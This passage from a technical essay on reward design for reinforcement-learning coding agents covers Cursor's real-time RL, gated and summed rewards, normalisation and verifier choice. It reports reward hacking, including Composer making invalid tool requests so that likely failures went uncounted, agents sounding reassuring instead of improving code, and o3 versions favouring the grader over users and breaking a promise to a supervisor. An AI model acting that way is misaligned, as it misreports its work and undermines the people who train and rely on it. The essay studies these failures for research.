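The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so data is plentiful. The trained version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This implies that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer to dismiss. That makes Tab less distracting, but these figures are little help in judging the quality of the code users accepted.

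In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that each cycle takes about five hours. In that time the system collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and checks it on benchmarks before release. In a comparison on live users, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the codebase, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

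Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failures wouldn't count. Cursor then began counting those requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward when it noticed that the agent was editing less and less.

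### Approval that comes too early

Jackson and colleagues argue that live users are harder to fool than a benchmark because they are trying to get something done. They say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. This is a good argument when users notice the fault, as with a broken checkout page, which will annoy them whatever the agent says about it.

User feedback is much weaker evidence of maintainability. Users can approve code without reading it, as the owner of wavesurfer.js probably did when he merged a faulty patch after four minutes. Wang and colleagues warn that user ratings may reflect surface impressions or accidental clicks, and may miss bugs that nobody has found yet. An edit may remain in the codebase because it is well designed or because nobody has opened the file since.

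The delay is harder to fix. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while the trouble with patch B begins when the shop changes its delivery threshold, perhaps six months later. Cursor could keep collecting evidence for that long, but at one update every five hours, the evidence would be about a model almost 900 versions old. Jackson and colleagues want feedback on the current model, because training on an older model's behaviour is harder and more likely to strengthen a habit past the point where it helps. Longer tasks will give users a more complete result, but users will still judge it when the agent finishes.

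An agent may also learn to please users instead of serving them. Users send fewer dissatisfied messages if the code improves, but also if the agent describes the same code more reassuringly. In the Qwen experiment, a model judge scored Span-KTO's communication on failed tasks 26.5% higher than plain imitation's, and its execution 13.9% higher. The team presents the clearer reports of failure as an improvement, and they are valuable. But we can't tell from users' reactions alone whether an agent has become more honest or just more agreeable.

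One advantage of user feedback over a general reward model is that it comes from people who know the project. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, whose coding patterns may differ from others'. A team that regularly has fixes moved to the right file could teach its agent where code belongs. But if a team accepts whatever works, Cursor's measures would count patch B as a success, because the edit stays in the codebase and the user doesn't complain.

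## Combining tests and quality scores in one reward

Tests can check that a patch works, and an analyser, a rubric or a model judge can score how well it is built. Tests and quality scores each fail in their own way as the only reward, so it makes sense to use both. But training needs a single number for each attempt, and how a trainer combines the scores strongly affects what the agent learns.

Let $t$ be 1 if a patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and let $q$ be a quality score from 0 to 1. A trainer can add the two, or use the test result as a gate, so that quality counts only if the patch passes:

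$$r_{\text{sum}} = 0.7t + 0.3q \qquad r_{\text{gate}} = t\,(0.7 + 0.3q)$$

With some invented quality scores, the rewards are:

| Patch | $t$ | $q$ | Sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Patch B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Serious attempt that fails the tests | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Empty patch | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

The empty patch gets the full quality score, as empty code did in REAL's early experiments. Both rewards rank patch A above patch B, which tests alone can't do.

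### When every attempt fails

Suppose the agent tries a hard task eight times and always fails, with seven serious attempts and one empty patch. When every attempt fails, the sum is effectively a quality-only reward, and here it gives the empty patch 0.30 and each of the others 0.15. The advantage formula turns these rewards into +2.65 for the empty patch and −0.38 for each of the others. A test-based reward would produce the same advantages for one correct patch and seven failures, so training pushes the agent towards submitting nothing as hard as it would push it towards the only working solution.

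Giving quality a smaller weight doesn't help. If every attempt has the same test result, the rewards differ only by $0.3q$, and the 0.3 cancels:

$$A_i = \frac{0.3\,q_i - 0.3\,\text{mean}(q)}{0.3\,\text{std}(q)} = \frac{q_i - \text{mean}(q)}{\text{std}(q)}$$

A weight of 0.01 would give the same advantages. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves the same point for any group in which one reward is slightly higher than the others.

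Under the gate, all eight attempts get zero and the agent learns nothing from the task, which is better than learning to give up. Masud and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums are common in published work, but they advise against any sum that lets a quality score make up for failed tests. Such sums are also risky because tidy code is usually easier to write than working code. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when one goal is much easier than another, a model often pursues the easy one whatever the weights. Results improved when the easy reward counted only once the hard one had reached a threshold.

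But the gate makes faulty tests more harmful. A good patch that fails an over-specific test gets no reward, whereas the sum would still give it up to 0.30. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined training on SWE-Gym, a set of tasks graded by tests. Of the groups of attempts that the model could learn from, 19.5% came from tasks whose tests reject some good patches, or 12.2% on a stricter count. With the faulty assertions disabled, about a fifth of the failed attempts at such tasks passed. Repairing or dropping those tasks seems better than replacing the gate with a sum, which would reward bad patches too.

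The gate also doesn't stop every degenerate solution. Kadam points out that code written for special cases can be correct but unmaintainable. Such code passes the gate, so the quality score has to penalize it.

### When every attempt passes

The gate has a problem of its own on easy tasks. Suppose all eight attempts resemble patch A, and the judge gives seven of them 0.90 and one 0.91. The rewards are 0.970 and 0.973, but normalization cancels the weight, as before, so the advantages are again −0.38 and +2.65. If the extra 0.01 is noise, the agent learns from it as strongly as it would from a rare success.

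Judges do vary that much, as Gerek and colleagues' repeated scoring showed. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that a judge's errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The chance that a patch gets an advantage with the right sign is then

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1 - 1/n}}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the patch's true distance from the group's average, $\sigma$ the typical size of the judge's errors, $n$ the number of attempts, and $\Phi(x)$ the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With eight attempts and errors of 0.04, a patch that is truly 0.01 better than average gets a positive advantage only about 61% of the time. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result. When the formula divides by the standard deviation, the minimum noise in the update grows in inverse proportion to the variance of the rewards in the group.

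Dividing is useful when the quality scores reflect real differences. If four of the eight passing attempts resemble patch A and four resemble patch B, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively, so training discourages the workaround. A reward based only on tests would score all eight the same and provide no training signal. As agents improve, every attempt will pass in more groups, and in those groups the advantages will depend only on the quality score.

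### Changing the scale

One remedy is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole training batch, which includes many tasks, or not to divide at all. The table compares the options, assuming a batch standard deviation of 0.44.

| Method | One patch at 0.91, seven at 0.90 | Four of patch A, four of patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | +2.65 and −0.38 | +1 and −1 |
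| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | +0.006 and −0.001 | +0.24 and −0.24 |
| Don't divide | +0.003 and −0.0004 | +0.105 and −0.105 |

Either change makes the noise negligible but keeps a clear preference for patch A. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy and finely graded, but made little difference on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards. Liu and colleagues saw no benefit from removing it when they trained a model to use tools, but their rewards came from fixed rules, so there was no noise from a judge to suppress.

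Their own method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them. Ordinary GRPO gives an attempt that earns two rewards the same advantage as one that earns a single reward, if the only other attempt earns none. GDPO gives the first attempt twice as much. This keeps information that the sum throws away, but it can make a noisy judge more powerful. Suppose four attempts pass and four fail, and the judge gives everything 0.90 except one failing patch, which gets 0.91. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, that patch's advantage is

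$$0.7 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times 2.65 = +0.09$$

Training would reinforce a patch that fails the tests if the judge scored it just 0.01 higher than the rest. GDPO's final step, which rescales the whole batch, wouldn't change the sign of the patch's advantage. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in agents trained to act as caregivers, where a high score for reaching the goal can outweigh a safety violation. Setting $q$ to zero for failing patches before normalising would prevent the failing patch from being reinforced, but wouldn't solve the case in which every attempt passes.

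A trainer could also replace the fine-grained score with a threshold, so that any patch with a $q$ of at least, for example, 0.7 counts as good. Scores of 0.90 and 0.91 would then earn the same reward, and noise in the score would change the reward only for patches near the threshold.

Ouyang and colleagues introduced rewards in stages. Their models trained first on format, then on syntax, then on Pylint's findings and finally on tests, moving on when recent performance passed a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8. For the diffusion model DiffuCoder, adding all four rewards from the start cut the share of HumanEval problems solved from 65.2% before training to 57.3%. Staging with the 0.8 threshold avoided most of that loss, but the resulting 64.6% was still slightly below the score before training. The experiment measured only whether the programs worked.

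### Quality as a tie-breaker

Another approach lets tests decide which attempts to strengthen, and uses quality only to divide the credit among them. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, built such a system at Xiaomi, called Gagar:

1. The agent attempts a task 16 times. The trainer keeps the group only if some attempts pass and some fail.
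2. Each attempt's starting advantage is its test result minus the group's average, with no division by the standard deviation.
3. A grading agent compares all the attempts in a shared workspace. It can read the project and run checks, and it must cite evidence for criticisms.
4. It ranks the passing patches on their approach, precision, minimality, side effects and consistency with the project, and may leave ties.
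5. Each passing patch gets a factor $f_i$ between 0 and 1, and its advantage becomes

$$A_i^{\star} = (1 - \bar{R})\,\frac{f_i}{\bar{f}}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the share of attempts that pass, and $\bar{f}$ is the average factor among them. Suppose two of eight attempts resemble patch A, two resemble patch B and four fail. Each passing attempt starts with an advantage of +0.5, and each failing attempt with −0.5. If patch A gets a factor of 1 and patch B gets 0.5, their advantages become +0.67 and +0.33. The advantages of the four passing attempts still add up to +2, which balances the −2 from the failures.

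When Dong and colleagues reduced the credit for weaker patches without giving it to better ones, the penalties for failure outweighed the rewards for success. The model's choices became more random, its attempts grew longer and its test results became unstable. When they gave that credit to better patches, the model had higher pass rates on DeepSWE later in training than a model trained on tests alone, and needed fewer steps and tokens. They compared the quality of passing patches in a blinded evaluation with a rubric, which doesn't show whether maintainers would agree with the ratings.

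Gagar can't reward an empty patch, and a slight preference by the grader has only a slight effect. But patch B still gets positive credit. If three attempts resemble patch B and one resembles patch A, the same factors give patch B a total of +1.2 and patch A +0.8. In the simplified model that Soubki and colleagues used, the workaround would therefore keep extending its lead, though more slowly than under tests alone. Patch B's factor would have to be less than a third of patch A's to reverse this.

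Gagar also discards groups in which every attempt passes, so the agent learns nothing from them. An agent that passes 90% of the time will pass all 16 attempts on about 19% of tasks, and this rises to about 85% of tasks for an agent that passes 99% of the time. As agents improve, the method will need harder tasks or a way to use the discarded groups.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeGrep*, also found it safer to apply a secondary signal to the advantage than to the reward. They trained an agent to find the files relevant to a bug. The model drifted about three times as far from its starting point when they multiplied the reward by an efficiency score as when they scaled the advantage (0.31 against 0.09 on a standard measure). However, the first formula penalised too many searches per turn, while the second gave less weight to attempts with too few, so where the signal was applied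 may not fully explain the difference.

### Quality as a filter

A trainer can keep the quality score out of the reward and use it to choose examples for the model to imitate. The Qwen team tried this in *The Verification Horizon* with programs that a strong model had written from specifications. An evaluator agent scored each program, and the team kept those with at least 8 points. Training on 9,139 of these examples raised a smaller model's benchmark score from 11.41 to 23.52, compared with 21.61 for the same number of randomly chosen examples. Training for longer on all 19,050 examples raised the score to 24.75.

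With a filter, the agent has less chance to learn the judge's weaknesses because it doesn't get a score for every attempt. It can still learn the judge's preferences from the examples that pass the filter. Kadam cites a project in which a model repeatedly revised code to improve security, and some of the results were overengineered and made worse training data.

### Three demands on a verifier

*The Verification Horizon* says a verifier should be scalable (practical to run on every attempt), faithful (its score reflects what people want) and robust (its score stays reliable while an agent is trying to raise it). The Qwen team argues that most verifiers meet only two of these requirements. The table extends the paper's assessment to analysers and adds evidence from earlier sections.

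| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | To behaviour on the chosen inputs | Fairly, with monitoring |
| Analysers | Yes, and very cheap | To what fixed rules can express | No; empty or padded code can score well |
| Model judges | Mostly | Potentially, but most checks compare them with tests | No; longer or more polished code can sway them |
| Expert reviewers | No | Most of all, though they disagree | Fairly, if they have time to read the code |

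The team rates model judges as faithful. That seems generous for maintainability, since nobody has shown that the judges' scores predict which working patches maintainers would reject. Model judges can also be slow. Gagar's grader took about 2,000 seconds per group on Claude Opus 5, and about 600 after Xiaomi trained a model for the job.

A gate combines the robustness of tests with a judge's broader assessment of the code, but only while some attempts fail the tests. Once all attempts pass, the reward is no more robust than the judge.

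### Do verifiers have to change as agents improve?

The Qwen team goes further and claims that no fixed reward can stay effective as an agent gets stronger, so developers must keep rebuilding the verifier. A verifier can become ineffective in two ways. It can give every attempt the same score, as tests do once the agent always passes them, or the agent can learn to exploit it, as Qwen's models did by writing longer web pages.

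The evidence that rebuilding is necessary is weaker. The team updated its behaviour monitor throughout training but compared it only with having no monitor, so the experiment can't show whether a fixed monitor would have done worse. Xiaomi trained two models of different sizes without changing its grader, and training remained stable. This suggests that a good verifier can last for at least one training run, but one successful system doesn't refute the claim, particularly as a grader can go wrong without making training unstable.

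Rebuilding a verifier can also make it worse. The Qwen team revised the instructions for its evaluator agent five times to correct problems such as repairing a program before grading it or excusing failed tests. With the fourth version, the program the evaluator rated highest, out of up to four, had the best test results 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9% with the first. The fifth version added more rules, and the figure fell to 59.6%.

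A developer should therefore expect a verifier to become less useful over time, but should have evidence before replacing it. If the reward keeps rising while a separate measure of quality stops rising or falls, the developer should examine the verifier. The separate measure has to stay the same when the verifier changes, or scores from before and after won't be comparable.

### Agents that learn to please the grader

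Even a well-combined reward may teach an agent to find out what its grader scores highly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this in the four versions of o3 mentioned earlier.

The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that OpenAI's grader preferred double quotation marks in code and that users preferred single ones. For the other, they said the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. If each copy used the style that its documents said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'. The researchers repeated the test with two ways of building lists and two ways of handling errors, and with OpenAI's leadership or invented European laws in place of the users.

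Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader on average, while their behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The effect went beyond style, as in one task where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that a late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

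Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. For one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The o3 results come from a single run, and most of the tasks were short.

Quality judges often score choices that should depend on the project, such as how to handle errors. If a judge generally gives higher scores to code that catches every error, an agent trained on those scores may write such code even for a project whose maintainers want errors to stop the program immediately. Adding more graders would cover more aspects of quality, but the agent could learn to score well with all of them and still ignore what the maintainers want.

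More graders might even strengthen reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because thinking about the reward helps on every task, while most other habits help only on some. That argument is about varied training in general, and nobody appears to have tested whether adding graders to the same tasks has this effect.

Rewarding agents for following each project's own written guidelines would help, because the code that scores well would then vary with what each project's maintainers want. To check whether this has worked, a developer could give the agent a project whose guidelines contradict the judge's usual preferences and see which it follows.

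### Testing a combined reward

A fair test would train three copies of one model on the same tasks, one on tests alone, one with a gate and one with a tie-breaker. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) is a good example to follow because it compared rewards using the same starting model, training issues, number of updates and budget for attempts. Adding a reward for how well the agent verified its work raised the share of issues solved from 39.6% to 40.7%, and a measure of the agent's verification from 28.5% to 38.4%.

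An equal-compute comparison also has to count the compute used for judging. If the judge adds a fifth to a run's compute, the tests-only copy should get a fifth more training. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of the quality score may come from the extra compute, as Kadam's matched-budget comparison found for many techniques that revise code.

The results may depend heavily on how much weight each part of the reward gets. In the same study, giving correctness less weight in the best reward raised the verification measure from 41.7% to 43.2% but cut the share of issues solved from 43.0% to 38.9%. Masud and colleagues recommend reporting results for several sets of weights and removing each part of the reward in turn to see what it contributes.

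The main outcome should be how maintainers judge the agent's patches on projects it did not train on. These maintainers should have had no part in writing the rubrics or training the judge. They should review test-passing patches blind, mixed with human ones, as METR's maintainers did. The comparison should use only tasks that all the copies solved, to separate quality from the ability to solve hard problems. If maintainers accept 40% of one copy's patches and 50% of another's, the gap reaches twice its standard error at about 200 patches from each. Three copies would need 600 reviews, or 100 hours at ten minutes each, which is far too slow for training but practical for an evaluation.

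The other measures should also play no part in the reward. Another agent could attempt the same later change on each copy's code, but detecting a gap the size of the one Pan and colleagues found would take about 600 runs per copy. An analyser with different rules would take less computation. The trainers should choose all these measures before they see any results, and shouldn't use them to decide when to stop training, because the agent would then be optimised for them too.
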